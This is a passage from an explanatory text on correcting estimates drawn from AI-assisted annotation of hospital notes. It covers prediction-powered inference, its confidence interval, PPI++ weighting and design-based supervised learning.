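Assisted annotators recorded a severity in 49% of these notes and unassisted annotators in 40%. The 22 notes in the top row might include many like the chest-pain note, where a score belongs to another pain. The average error is 49% − 40%, or 9 points, so the corrected estimate is

50% − 9% = 41%

The uncertainty has two sources, the limited number of notes in the large set and the limited number used to measure the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine them in this 95% confidence interval:

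corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

In the example, n is 200 and N is 800. The variance of the errors is 0.122 and that of the assisted labels is 0.25, which gives a corrected estimate of 41% ± 6.0 points. Using only the 200 unassisted labels would give 40% ± 6.8 points, so the assisted labels add a little precision. The uncorrected estimate, 50% ± 3.5 points, has the narrowest interval of the three, but that interval does not include the corrected estimate.

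The benefit depends on how closely the assisted labels match the unassisted ones. When they match poorly, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the unassisted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) largely avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight the predictions (here, the assisted labels) receive. In the example, the best weight is about 0.59, and the estimate becomes 40.6% ± 5.0 points.

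A related method, design-based supervised learning, requires knowing how likely each note was to be selected for trusted labelling. If the hospital samples difficult notes more often, the method gives the correction for each difficult note less weight, so that these notes do not dominate the result. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) reports low bias across 18 text-classification tasks from the social sciences, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

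Both methods treat the trusted labels as correct. If unassisted annotators regularly overlook a severity score, the correction will shift the estimate toward their error, which is another reason to have two people label some of the notes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the second method to trusted labels that contain errors. The sample must also be representative, and the model must not have been trained on it. A model trained on the 200 notes would make fewer mistakes on them than on the other 800, so the correction would be too small.

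The correction changes a total, an average or a relationship between variables, but not the individual labels. The hospital could report that about 41% of notes record the severity of chest pain while its dataset still lists the incorrect 7/10 for this patient. Before training a model on the assisted notes, the hospital would have to review them to find and fix such errors.
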